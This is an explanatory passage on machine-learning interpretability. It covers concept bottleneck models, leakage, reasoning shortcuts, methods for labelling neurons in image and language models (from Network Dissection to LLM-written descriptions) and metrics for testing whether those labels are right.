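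Probabilistic concept bottleneck models, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2023, add a separate measure of uncertainty. They represent each concept as a normal distribution over possible internal representations, with a wider spread meaning more uncertainty, and carry this uncertainty through to the final answer. According to the summary in *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026), uncertainty in tests on birds and other animals rose when something hid the relevant part of the picture, and was higher where the model made more mistakes. It also helped people choose which concepts to correct. But *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) shows sample pictures in which such a model assigned low uncertainty to concepts that were visibly unclear. That paper promotes a rival method and describes these examples as limited.

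*Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* describes how networks can learn from uncertain annotations, such as "70 percent sure", instead of a forced yes or no. Because human annotation is expensive, some developers use other models to produce it. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a system that gets a list of concepts from a language model and scores pictures against them with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. In *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Li and Huai (2026) estimate how reliable each machine-written annotation is, with statistical guarantees, and account for this during training.

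### Language models with a concept layer

A language model needs far more concepts than a bird classifier. Steerling-8B, a language model that Guide Labs released in February 2026, has more than 33,000. As Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, their software extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents and merged them into a list of concepts. They then trained an annotator model and used it to label more than a trillion tokens of text with these concepts.

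The concept layer sits between the transformer and the final step that scores possible tokens. Each concept adds separately to a token's score, so anyone can calculate exactly how much "medicine" or "humor" contributed. The calculation doesn't show whether a neuron's name is right. No list of concepts covers everything in human writing, so the model also has 101,196 unnamed concepts, according to Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?*. In earlier models of this kind, an extra loss encouraged the unnamed concepts to carry different information from the named ones.

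Madsen and colleagues trained models of many sizes with and without the concept layer to measure how much it reduced accuracy. The reduction was small and did not grow with model size, and larger models predicted the named concepts more accurately. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10 percent of the scores of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

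Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) reported less encouraging results from an outside test in *Interpretability without actionability*. They gave the model 400 patient messages, 144 of which described a medical hazard, and it detected 51 of those hazards. They then tried to correct its mistakes on the cases physicians had written for the study. For each case, they picked the 20 concepts whose activations best separated detected from missed hazards of that type, and set those activations to fixed values.

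| Concepts changed | Missed hazards corrected (of 85) | Detected hazards lost (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related, switched off | 17 | 25 |
| Random, switched off | 26 | 29 |

The difference between the rows was not statistically significant. Oddly, switching hazard-related concepts off worked better than switching them on. The test covers a single task, and it doesn't prove that the names are wrong, because information about the hazard may have reached the answer through the unnamed concepts. Koh and colleagues had warned in 2020 that if a network has a path around its named concepts, nobody can cleanly change just one of them.

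### Leakage

Even without such a path, a concept neuron can carry task information that its concept does not contain, which researchers call leakage. The joint loss encourages leakage because f can use anything in the concept layer that improves the final answer. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) examined joint models on the same bird and knee tasks. For birds, it used a λ of 0.01, which gives concept errors a hundredth of their normal weight.

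*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) showed that joint training is not the only cause. In one experiment, a model had to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even using just two concepts, "this is a 4" and "this is a 5". If the neurons gave only yes or no, f would get every 4 and 5 right and have to guess the rest. Half of the other eight digits are odd, so f could reach only 60 percent accuracy if all ten digits were equally common. But the neurons output probabilities. Because a 9 looks a little like a 4, the "this is a 4" neuron might output 0.08 for a 9 and 0.001 for a 0, and f can learn that 0.08 usually means "odd". Concepts unrelated to the task also leaked information, as did random concepts, and adding more random concepts increased the leakage.

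*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures the amount with entropy, H, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss:

leakage = H(answer, given yes-or-no concepts) − H(answer, given those and the probabilities)

In the digit example, f leaves no uncertainty about two digits in ten and one bit about each of the other eight, so the first term is 0.8 bits. If the probabilities reduced this to 0.3 bits, the leakage would be 0.5 bits. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) also describes leakage between concepts, as when a "beak" neuron carries extra information about feathers.

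The most direct remedy for leakage is to train the concepts separately and round each output to 0 or 1 before f receives it. This stops leakage by construction, but erases the difference between 0.51 and 0.99. Another approach represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of one, which can recover accuracy when the set of concepts is incomplete. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that these richer representations tend to leak more.

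*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defends leakage on the grounds that a model restricted to an incomplete list of concepts can lose much of its accuracy. Leakage between concepts may also help a network correct its errors. Whether leakage is acceptable depends on what people want from the neurons. Someone who needs only a good species prediction may accept it, but someone who reads "4: 0.08" as an 8 percent chance of a 4 will misunderstand how f uses that number.

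### Reasoning shortcuts

A leaky neuron still roughly tracks its concept, but a neuron in a reasoning shortcut can have the wrong meaning altogether. Soft encodings allow these shortcuts, which can arise when people supply a rule and the correct final answers but do not label the concepts.

Suppose a network sees two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, and has to say whether they differ. The rule is exclusive or (XOR). If the network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, its answers stay the same:

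| True digits | Correct answer | Digits as the network reads them | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Replacing both digits with their opposites never changes whether they differ, so no number of training examples can reveal the swap. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025), van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues trained a network on this task 20 times. It learned to answer correctly in all 20 runs, but in 11 of them it had swapped the digits.

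Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, showed how to count the possible shortcuts. Let α be a way of translating true concepts into the network's concepts, and β the rule. A translation goes undetected if, for every combination of concepts g in the training data:

β(α(g)) = β(g)

In the XOR task, a network can read each of the four pairs of digits as either of the two pairs that give the same answer. That makes 2⁴ = 16 ways to read the pairs without getting an answer wrong, of which one is correct and 15 are shortcuts. If the same small network reads each digit separately, it has only four options: read the digits correctly, swap 0 and 1, always output 0, or always output 1. Only the first two give the right answers, so swapping is the only shortcut left.

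Processing digits separately can remove all shortcuts when there are three digits, because reading every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 changes their XOR. Marconato and colleagues trained 30 accurate models on the three-digit task with each of three methods. Every model learned a shortcut, even though they received the true digits instead of pictures. When the researchers forced the models to process each digit separately, none learned a shortcut. With four digits, swapping 0s and 1s leaves the XOR unchanged, so the shortcut is possible again. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) reports that every model it tested on the four-digit task got the answers right but only 50 percent of the concepts.

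The same problem appears in more realistic tasks, such as one that uses dashcam pictures and the rule that a car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. A network can satisfy the rule with a "red light" neuron that also responds to pedestrians. If engineers reuse this neuron in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance might drive at people. On real driving scenes with 21 concepts, Marconato and colleagues' model scored 71.4 out of 100 for choosing actions but only 39.4 for recognising the concepts. These are F1 scores, which penalise both false alarms and misses.

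### What removes a shortcut

The obvious remedy is to annotate some concepts, as in a concept bottleneck model. In the two-digit XOR task with a shared network, a single picture annotated as "0" would in principle rule out the swap. In harder tasks, a few annotations may not be enough. Marconato and colleagues trained models to add two digits using only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, chosen so that the models could get all the sums right while confusing odd and even digits. They combined annotations with two other remedies. An entropy penalty encourages the network to use all the digits about equally often, and a reconstruction penalty requires it to redraw the picture from its concepts. The table gives F1 scores for recognising the digits:

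| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Some annotations | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Annotations and entropy penalty | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

DeepProbLog and Semantic Loss use probability to measure agreement with the rule, while Logic Tensor Networks use degrees of truth. Without a remedy, all three methods learned shortcuts, regardless of the logic they used. The best remedy differed between methods. On the driving task, annotations raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered its action score from 71.4 to 68.2.

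Designers can also change the task. If the network has to report the sum of two binary digits instead of their XOR, the swap fails because 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 have different answers. In another experiment, models that learned addition and multiplication together scored at least 98 percent F1 on digit recognition, while those that learned only addition scored about 0. But a suitable second task is not always easy to find, as Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. They add that a reconstruction penalty cannot detect a pure swap, because a network can still redraw a 0 from a neuron named "1".

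*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) offers a procedure that checks, before training, whether a set of rules allows shortcuts. It also proves that this problem is coNP-complete, so any method that always gives the right answer is likely to be too slow for some large tasks.

### Neurons that admit doubt about their meaning

If a shortcut can't be removed, the network can at least be made less confident about the affected concepts. In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) train several networks in turn on the same task. The training rewards each new network for getting the final answers right, for predicting concepts differently from the earlier networks, and for being uncertain about those concepts. The method, called bears, then averages the networks' concept predictions.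 The networks agree on a concept if the task determines what it must mean, so the average stays near 0 or 1. Otherwise they disagree, and the average moves towards 0.5.

For the XOR task, one network might read a pair of pictures as 0, 1 and another as 1, 0. Averaging the two gives each reading a probability of 0.5, and this doesn't reduce accuracy because the answer is 1 in both. Van Krieken and colleagues proved that a single network with independent concept neurons can't split the probability this way. If each neuron outputs 0.5, all four combinations have a probability of 0.25, including 0, 0 and 1, 1, for which the answer is 0, so the network finds both answers equally likely. To express the doubt correctly, a network has to assign probabilities to combinations of concepts.

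The bears paper measured the expected calibration error of the concepts, where lower is better. The sums in its digit task used the digits 0 to 4 and were chosen so that only the meaning of 0 was certain.

| Test | DeepProbLog | With probabilistic concepts | With bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, sums seen in training | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Digits, new sums | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Driving scenes | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

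Probabilistic concept bottlenecks helped little with digits, probably because the pictures were clear and only the meanings were in doubt. With the bears method, the model was uncertain about every digit except 0, as it should have been. The remaining errors with bears are still large, especially on driving scenes, and the method does not correct any meanings. Training also takes longer because the researchers used five to ten networks.

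With bears, a concept neuron's output of 0.5 on a perfectly clear "1" reflects low confidence in the neuron's assigned meaning, whereas an ordinary probability of 0.5 would suggest that the picture is hard to read. People can't tell from the number alone which kind of doubt is responsible, but they can use either kind to decide where annotations would help most. In a task with coloured shapes, the researchers asked for annotations of the objects about which the model was least certain. After 50 requests, the model with bears recognised more than 90 percent of concepts correctly. Without bears, asking about the least certain objects worked no better than choosing at random, and accuracy levelled off at about 75 percent.

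## Labels inferred from what makes a neuron fire

When nobody chose a neuron's meaning in advance, researchers can try to infer it from what makes the neuron fire. They run many inputs through the trained network, note which ones make the neuron most active, and look for a description that fits those inputs and few others. Annotated pictures can help with this, and they can also be used to train a neuron to represent a chosen concept, as in a concept bottleneck model. The methods for inferring labels differ mainly in whether the descriptions come from a fixed list of concepts, formulas built from such a list, the category system of an encyclopaedia, or a language model.

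### Overlap between a neuron and a concept

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) labelled neurons in image networks by comparing where a neuron responds and where a concept appears in a picture. The method is for convolutional networks, which apply the same neuron at every position in a picture, much as a transformer applies the same neuron at every token. Each neuron therefore produces a grid of numbers, called an activation map, for each picture.

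To supply the concepts, Bau and colleagues merged several existing image collections into one, called Broden. It has labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, most of them attached to individual pixels. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The method then takes five steps:

1. Run every picture through the network and record the neuron's activation at every position.
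2. Find the threshold that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5 percent of positions in the whole collection.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its picture and mark the pixels above the threshold. These pixels are the neuron's mask.
4. Compare this mask with the mask of each concept, which consists of all the pixels with that label.
5. Label the neuron with the concept that matches best.

Because each neuron has its own threshold, it doesn't matter whether its activations peak at 0.8 or at 9. The measure of how well two masks match is intersection over union (IoU):

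IoU = pixels in both masks / pixels in at least one mask

Suppose a neuron's mask covers 1,000 pixels, the "feathers" mask covers 3,000, and 500 pixels are in both. Together the masks cover 3,500 pixels, so the IoU is 500/3,500, or 0.14.

Bau and colleagues count a neuron as a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04. This threshold is low, since two masks of equal size reach it if they share about 8 percent of their pixels. But high scores are impossible for many concepts, because the neuron's mask covers only about 0.5 percent of positions. A concept that covers 5 percent of positions in the same pictures can score at most 0.1, even if the neuron never responds to anything else. An IoU of 0.14 does not mean that the label has a 14 percent chance of being right, although Bau and colleagues describe IoU as a "confidence score".

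People also judged the labels. For each neuron, they looked at 15 pictures with the regions where it responded most strongly highlighted, and decided whether a phrase described most of them. The test covered only neurons that people had been able to interpret. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, the judges accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels and 91 percent of labels written by other people. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 percent. Early layers respond to simple patterns, for which Broden has few words. When the right word is missing, the method may choose a related one that is too specific. For example, people described one neuron as responding to horizontal lines, while the method labelled it "crosswalk".

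Bau and colleagues also tested whether it makes sense to label single neurons at all. They replaced the 256 neurons of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them. The next layer could undo this mixing exactly, so the network could still give the same answers. The mixtures matched 80 percent fewer concepts than the original neurons, whereas they should have matched about as many if concepts were spread evenly over all possible mixtures. In this network, at least, individual neurons were much better places to look for concepts than random mixtures.

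### Formulas instead of single words

A single concept is often too crude to describe what a neuron responds to. Network Dissection labelled one neuron "bullring" (IoU 0.05), although the neuron responds to sports fields in general, except football fields. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) kept the masks and the IoU but allowed labels that join several concepts with AND, OR and NOT. One neuron's label became "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

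A made-up example shows how such a formula can improve the match. Suppose the neuron's mask covers 100 pixels, of which 60 are water, 30 are river and 10 are something else, and none of these water or river pixels are blue. Across all the pictures, 200 pixels are labeled "water", of which 120 are blue, and another 80 are labeled "river", of which 40 are blue.

| Label | Pixels with the label | Shared with the neuron | IoU |
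|---|---|---|---|
| water | 200 | 60 | 60/240 = 0.25 |
| water OR river | 280 | 90 | 90/290 = 0.31 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 120 | 90 | 90/130 = 0.69 |

Adding "river" captures more of the neuron's responses, and excluding blue removes pixels to which it does not respond.

Mu and Andreas used beam search because there are far too many formulas to try them all. The program starts with the ten best single concepts and combines each with every other concept in every permitted way. It keeps the ten best results, extends them by another concept, and repeats this until the formulas reach a maximum length. For 512 neurons in an image network, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. The "bullring" neuron's IoU rose from 0.05 to 0.17.

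Part of this gain is automatic, because a search that allows longer formulas can always keep a shorter one, so the best score can't fall. Mu and Andreas therefore read the formulas for 128 neurons themselves and judged that 69 percent described a meaningful combination. The other neurons responded to at least some unrelated things. Some of the meaningful formulas looked odd at first. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" described a neuron that responds to vertical rails, which had no label in the image collection.

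The same approach works on text if the concepts are words instead of pixels. Mu and Andreas applied it to a network that predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One neuron responded mainly when the first sentence contained "man" and the second did not, and it pushed the network towards "contradiction". In the image network, predictions tended to be more accurate when well-described neurons were active (a correlation of 0.31). In the sentence network they tended to be less accurate (−0.60), probably because a neuron that a short formula about words can describe is relying on a crude shortcut, which its label can reveal.

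Beam search can miss the best formula because it never returns to options it has dropped. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents a search that always finds the formula with the highest IoU, given a maximum length and a fixed way of building formulas. It calculates the highest score that each partial formula could still reach and discards those that cannot lead to the best formula. In tests on three image networks with up to three concepts per formula, beam search missed the optimal formula for 9, 23 and 39 percent of neurons. The scores differed little. For the affected neurons in one network, the average was 0.073 with beam search and 0.077 with the optimal search.

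A small difference in score can still mean a different label. Beam search labelled one neuron "(table OR sink) AND white", while the best formula was "(white AND table) OR sink", which also covers sinks that aren't white. In another case, two formulas had exactly the same score:

- (ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room
- (flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit

The formulas differ only on images of a ball pit in a dining room, and the image collection contains none. Beam search selected the formula that excludes this case, without evidence for the exclusion. A formula can therefore look more precise than the data justify.

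### What weaker activations mean

These labels describe only the top 0.5 percent of a neuron's activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) divides each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges and searches for a separate formula for each range. A faster search makes this practical by cutting the time per neuron from about an hour to less than two minutes.

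The average IoU over the five ranges was 0.15, compared with 0.08 for formulas that covered only the highest activations. But most of the improvement came from the weakest activations, where the labels were often lists of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey". When the researchers applied the method to untrained networks, every range got this sort of label, which they call a default label.

| Activation range | Average IoU | Neurons with a default label |
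|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% |

The labels are thus least meaningful in the activation range with the highest IoU. Very common concepts overlap with a widespread weak response by chance, so an IoU is hard to interpret without the IoU of an untrained network for comparison.

The middle ranges are more informative. One neuron responded to streets throughout, but in more specific settings as its activation rose. Another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different activation ranges. For a neuron of this kind, activations of 4 and 9 can indicate different things, so it would be a mistake to treat the number as a degree of truth for one proposition.

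### Labels from an ontology

*CoSy* (2024) notes that formula methods of this kind need pictures with labelled regions and are mainly suited to convolutional neurons. Labelling regions by hand is slow and limits the vocabulary to the concepts that annotators marked. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) instead let users type in any list of concepts and used a segmentation model to assign one to each pixel. For the highest activation range, the average IoU was 0.079 with the model's masks and 0.070 with human ones. However, the labels then depend on the segmentation model, which may make mistakes.

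Concept induction requires only a list of the objects in a picture, not their locations. *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) used it to label hidden neurons, and the method also produced the "sideboard" and "buffet" labels mentioned earlier. The vocabulary comes from an ontology (a formal description of categories and the relations between them), in this case a hierarchy of about 2 million categories derived from Wikipedia.

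In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure for 64 neurons in a network that recognises ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets. For each neuron, they collected a positive set of pictures that drove it to at least 80 percent of its maximum and a negative set that drove it to at most 20 percent. They linked each picture to the ontology by matching the objects in it to categories with the same names. A program then searched for a category, or a combination of categories, that applied to all the positive pictures and none of the negative ones.

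The ontology lets the program use labels that no annotator wrote. Suppose there are three positive pictures, one of a sparrow, one of an owl and one of a hen. The ontology classes all three as birds, so the program can deduce that "bird" applies to every picture. Network Dissection would have to choose one of the three labels unless someone had marked the pixels as "bird".

A perfect label seldom exists, so the program ranks candidates by coverage:

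coverage = (positive pictures the label fits + negative pictures it does not fit) / all pictures in both sets

If there are 10 positive and 90 negative pictures, and "bird" fits 9 of the positives and 9 of the negatives, its coverage is (9 + 81)/100 = 0.9. But a label that fits no pictures would also score (0 + 90)/100 = 0.9. When negative pictures greatly outnumber positive ones, a label can have high coverage mainly because it is rare. For example, "bushes" was a lower-ranked candidate for the neuron that received the label "crosswalk". It had a coverage of 0.993, yet only 48 percent of new pictures found by searching for bushes activated the neuron. Dalal and colleagues therefore treat every label as a hypothesis until they have tested it on new pictures. Only 20 of the 64 neurons had a label that passed their first check.

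With 2 million categories, the search has to be fast. *Efficient Concept Induction for Description Logics* (2018) describes ECII, the program used for this search. ECII works out what follows from the ontology only once, while an older program, DL-Learner, does this again for every candidate label. However, ECII searches a narrower range of labels.

An ontology can also describe how a picture looks instead of what it contains. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, examined networks that recognise plants, weeds and crop diseases. Earlier work had shown that some of these networks do better than chance on tiny patches that contain mostly background. To find out what neurons respond to in such patches, the researchers computed 338 measurements of each patch, such as edge strength and texture coarseness.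 They divided each measurement into ranges and entered these in the ontology, so that a neuron could be labelled as responding to a certain kind of texture. Of 48,013 pairings of a neuron with a visual feature, 27.4 percent were confirmed on new pictures. The rate was 40.2 percent in the middle layers and 12.0 percent in the deepest ones. This fits Bau and colleagues' finding that colours and textures dominate the early layers while more objects and parts appear in later ones, and it suggests that the vocabulary used for labels should be chosen to suit the layer.

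### CLIP-Dissect

CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to match pictures with words, so it needs no labelled pictures. CLIP scores each word in a list against each test picture, which gives every word a pattern of scores across the pictures. The neuron's activations on the same pictures form another pattern. CLIP-Dissect labels the neuron with the word whose pattern is most similar to the neuron's, as measured by weighted pointwise mutual information. Dalal and colleagues compared CLIP-Dissect with their own method, using CLIP-Dissect's standard list of the 20,000 most common English words.

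Anyone can therefore use CLIP-Dissect on a new collection of pictures without paying for annotation. However, the labels depend on which pictures CLIP matches to a word such as "feathers", and it is hard to check why CLIP matches them. In the comparison, CLIP-Dissect used only 22 different words for the 64 neurons, which suggests that many of its labels were too general to tell one neuron from another. Dalal and colleagues also object that the method may choose "zebra" for a neuron that responds to stripes, and that common words are a poor vocabulary for specialised fields such as medicine. They developed a competing method, and their comparison covers one layer of one network.

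### Describing neurons in sentences

A neuron in a language model may respond to something that no list of concepts contains, such as the second half of a web address. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had one language model describe the neurons of another in ordinary sentences. GPT-4 wrote the descriptions, and the neurons belonged to GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. Their procedure has four steps:

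1. Run a large amount of text through the model and collect the excerpts on which the neuron is most active.
2. Give GPT-4 these excerpts, with the neuron's activation next to each token, and have it write a description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give GPT-4 only the description and some other text, and have it predict the neuron's activation on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

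The correlation is the simulation score. It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The following made-up example compares two descriptions of a neuron that responds to birds:

| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "names of birds" | Predicted from "nouns" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| sparrow | 9 | 8 | 8 |
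| ate | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| my | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| hat | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| **Simulation score** | | **0.99** | **0.58** |

The label "nouns" gets a lower score because it wrongly predicts a strong response to "hat". However, the score doesn't depend on the overall size of the predictions, so if every prediction were half the real activation, the correlation would still be 1.

The first descriptions scored poorly. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, report that only about 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8. The average score was 0.151. Later work improved both the writing and the scoring of descriptions, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

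### A description for every neuron

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce applied an improved version of this procedure to all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta. These neurons can have positive or negative activations, so each received one description for each sign. One neuron had its most negative activations on places in the Pacific Northwest, such as Portland and Puget Sound, and strongly positive activations on phrases such as "east coast" and "eastern Sierra".

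The biggest improvement came from writing many descriptions and keeping the best. For one neuron, the system produced these five:

| Description (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|
| specific technical terms | 0.04 |
| tokens with certain capital letters, especially A and B | 0.28 |
| word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" | 0.86 |
| terms from technical or official documents | 0.01 |
| mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |

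The neuron's excerpts came from several languages and subjects, so most guesses about their topic failed. Only one description identified the letters they had in common. For each neuron in the full set, the system wrote 25 descriptions and chose the one with the highest simulation score. To make this affordable, the researchers trained a small model to make the predictions. The project cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

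They compared the results with human descriptions for 100 randomly chosen neurons. One of the researchers spent six hours writing roughly three descriptions per neuron and could see the scores while revising them. On new text, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55. This comparison favoured the automatic system, because the predicting model had learned from descriptions of the same kind. When a larger model without this training made the predictions, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. The automatic descriptions still scored higher, but the drop shows that a simulation score depends on the predicting model as well as the description. For this reason, and because the models and texts were different, the gap between 0.61 and the earlier 0.151 doesn't show how much the descriptions themselves improved.

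The scores also mostly reflect strong activations. The test text for each neuron was the 20 excerpts with the highest activations and five random ones. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions may not cover weaker activations, although these sometimes influence the model's behaviour. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

### Splitting a description into parts

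A single sentence works badly for a neuron that responds to several different things, because it may mention only one of them or be so vague that it covers all of them and much else. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) therefore writes several descriptions per neuron. It first drafts broad descriptions from the excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly. A language model splits these drafts into separate conditions, such as "activates on the symbol #" and "activates at the start of a line of code". The system then groups conditions with similar meanings and takes one from each group. In up to five rounds of revision, it proposes eight new wordings, scores them by simulation and keeps the best.

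The system splits the drafts rather than the activations, so it can't recover a meaning that the drafts missed. Liu and colleagues tested it on 200 frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three language models. Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B received about five descriptions on average, and those in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B received a little over two. Revision raised the average simulation score in every layer tested, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in an early layer of Llama. This comparison is only with a version of the system that skips revision, so it shows that rewriting a description helps, but not that several descriptions predict a neuron's activity better than one good description would.

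The number of descriptions is also not a reliable count of a neuron's meanings. One neuron in Llama received three descriptions: the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for an institution or event, and towns and cities anywhere in the world. The second includes the first, and the third includes both, so the neuron may have a single meaning, "names of towns", and respond more strongly to some towns than to others.

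### Formula or sentence

The most obvious difference between formulas and sentences as labels is vocabulary. A formula can use only the concepts on a fixed list, such as the 1,105 that Mu and Andreas had or the 2 million in the Wikipedia hierarchy. If the right concept is missing, the formula has to approximate it, so a neuron for vertical rails was labelled with cradles, buses and fire escapes. Someone describing the neuron in a sentence can just write "vertical rails". Sentences can also describe spelling, position in a text, or what a passage is about, which are hard to list in advance.

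Formulas are more precise than sentences. Given the masks, "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" is either true or false of each pixel, so two researchers who calculate its IoU will get the same answer. A reader has to decide what a sentence covers, and different readers give different results, as the drop from 0.61 to 0.38 showed. Feldhus and Kopf add that language models often write descriptions that are too broad, and that changing the instructions or the model can produce a different description of the same neuron. But a formula is only as precise as the masks for its concepts. Annotators may disagree about where a river ends, or a segmentation model may draw the boundary in the wrong place.

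Formulas also make it easier to state what a neuron ignores. The search tries AND NOT with every concept and keeps the exception if the IoU improves, as it did with football fields. In Choi and colleagues' system, the model that writes the descriptions receives only excerpts on which the neuron is strongly active, so it has little basis for stating exceptions. The five random excerpts used in scoring penalise very broad descriptions but are unlikely to include near misses, such as a football field for a neuron that responds to other sports fields. Choi and colleagues found that people who want to alter a model's behaviour through its neurons need to know about related cases where a neuron stays inactive.

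The two kinds of label also differ in what they predict about the strength of a response. A formula describes a mask, so it predicts only whether an activation falls within a range. A model that reads a sentence such as "names of birds" can make a graded prediction, such as 8 for "sparrow" and 3 for "nest", but the grading comes from the model because the sentence contains no numbers. Neither kind of label turns the activation into a degree of truth or a probability.

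In practice, the two forms overlap. NeuronScope's list of conditions is in effect a formula joined by OR, with sentences in place of concepts, and the segmentation method lets people build formulas from any words they like. A description such as "water unless it is blue" is easy to check as a formula and easy to read as a sentence, but either version could come from a set of pictures in which every blue patch of water was a swimming pool. The neuron might then be not responding to pools, rather than to blue water in general, and neither the IoU nor the simulation score could distinguish the two without a picture of other blue water, such as a lake.

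## Testing whether a neuron's label is right

A label is a hypothesis about a neuron, and evidence raises confidence in it only if some rival label predicts a different result. For the neuron that may be excluding swimming pools rather than blue water, a picture of a blue lake is a useful test because the neuron should respond only if the swimming pool label is right. Both labels predict a response to a picture of a brown river, so that picture wouldn't help choose between them.

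### Two claims in one label

Anyone who labels a neuron "feathers" is making two claims: that feathers are present when the neuron fires, and that the neuron fires when feathers are present. Firing here means exceeding an activation level that the researchers choose. Suppose they test the neuron on 100,000 pictures:

| | Feathers | No feathers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron fires | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
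| Neuron does not fire | 200 | 97,800 | 98,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of firings that coincide with feathers, 800/2,000 = 0.4. Recall is the share of feather pictures that make the neuron fire, 800/1,000 = 0.8. The neuron fires for most feather pictures, but someone who concludes "feathers" every time it fires will be wrong 60 percent of the time. False firings and missed feather pictures both lower intersection over union, which here is 800/2,200, or 0.36.

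Accuracy, the share of pictures on which the neuron and the label agree, is 98.6 percent. Like coverage in concept induction, it can be high just because a label is rare. The label "unicorn" would score 98.0 percent, even though no picture in the collection shows one.

Many common checks test only one of the two claims. When researchers show people the pictures that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether the label fits, they measure precision, and only for the neuron's highest activations. The test of neuron 62 on new pictures of sideboards and buffets measured recall.

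### Scores that miss a wrong label

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) fits 19 published evaluation methods into one framework. Each method compares a neuron's activations across all inputs with scores for how much the concept is present in each input. The scores can come from annotators, a model or newly generated inputs, and can apply to whole pictures, pixels or tokens. The methods also differ in their dataset and in the metric used for the comparison. The paper examines these metrics with two sanity checks.

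Both checks start from a label that fits and then spoil it. The missing labels test deletes half of the concept's occurrences at random, which imitates a label that is too narrow, such as "white feathers". The extra labels test adds as many false occurrences as there were true ones, which imitates a label that is too broad, such as "feathers or fur". A usable metric should fall in both cases. If a neuron fires on exactly the 1,000 pictures with feathers, the results are:

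| Metric | Correct label | Half the occurrences deleted | Occurrences doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Intersection over union | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.995 | 0.99 |

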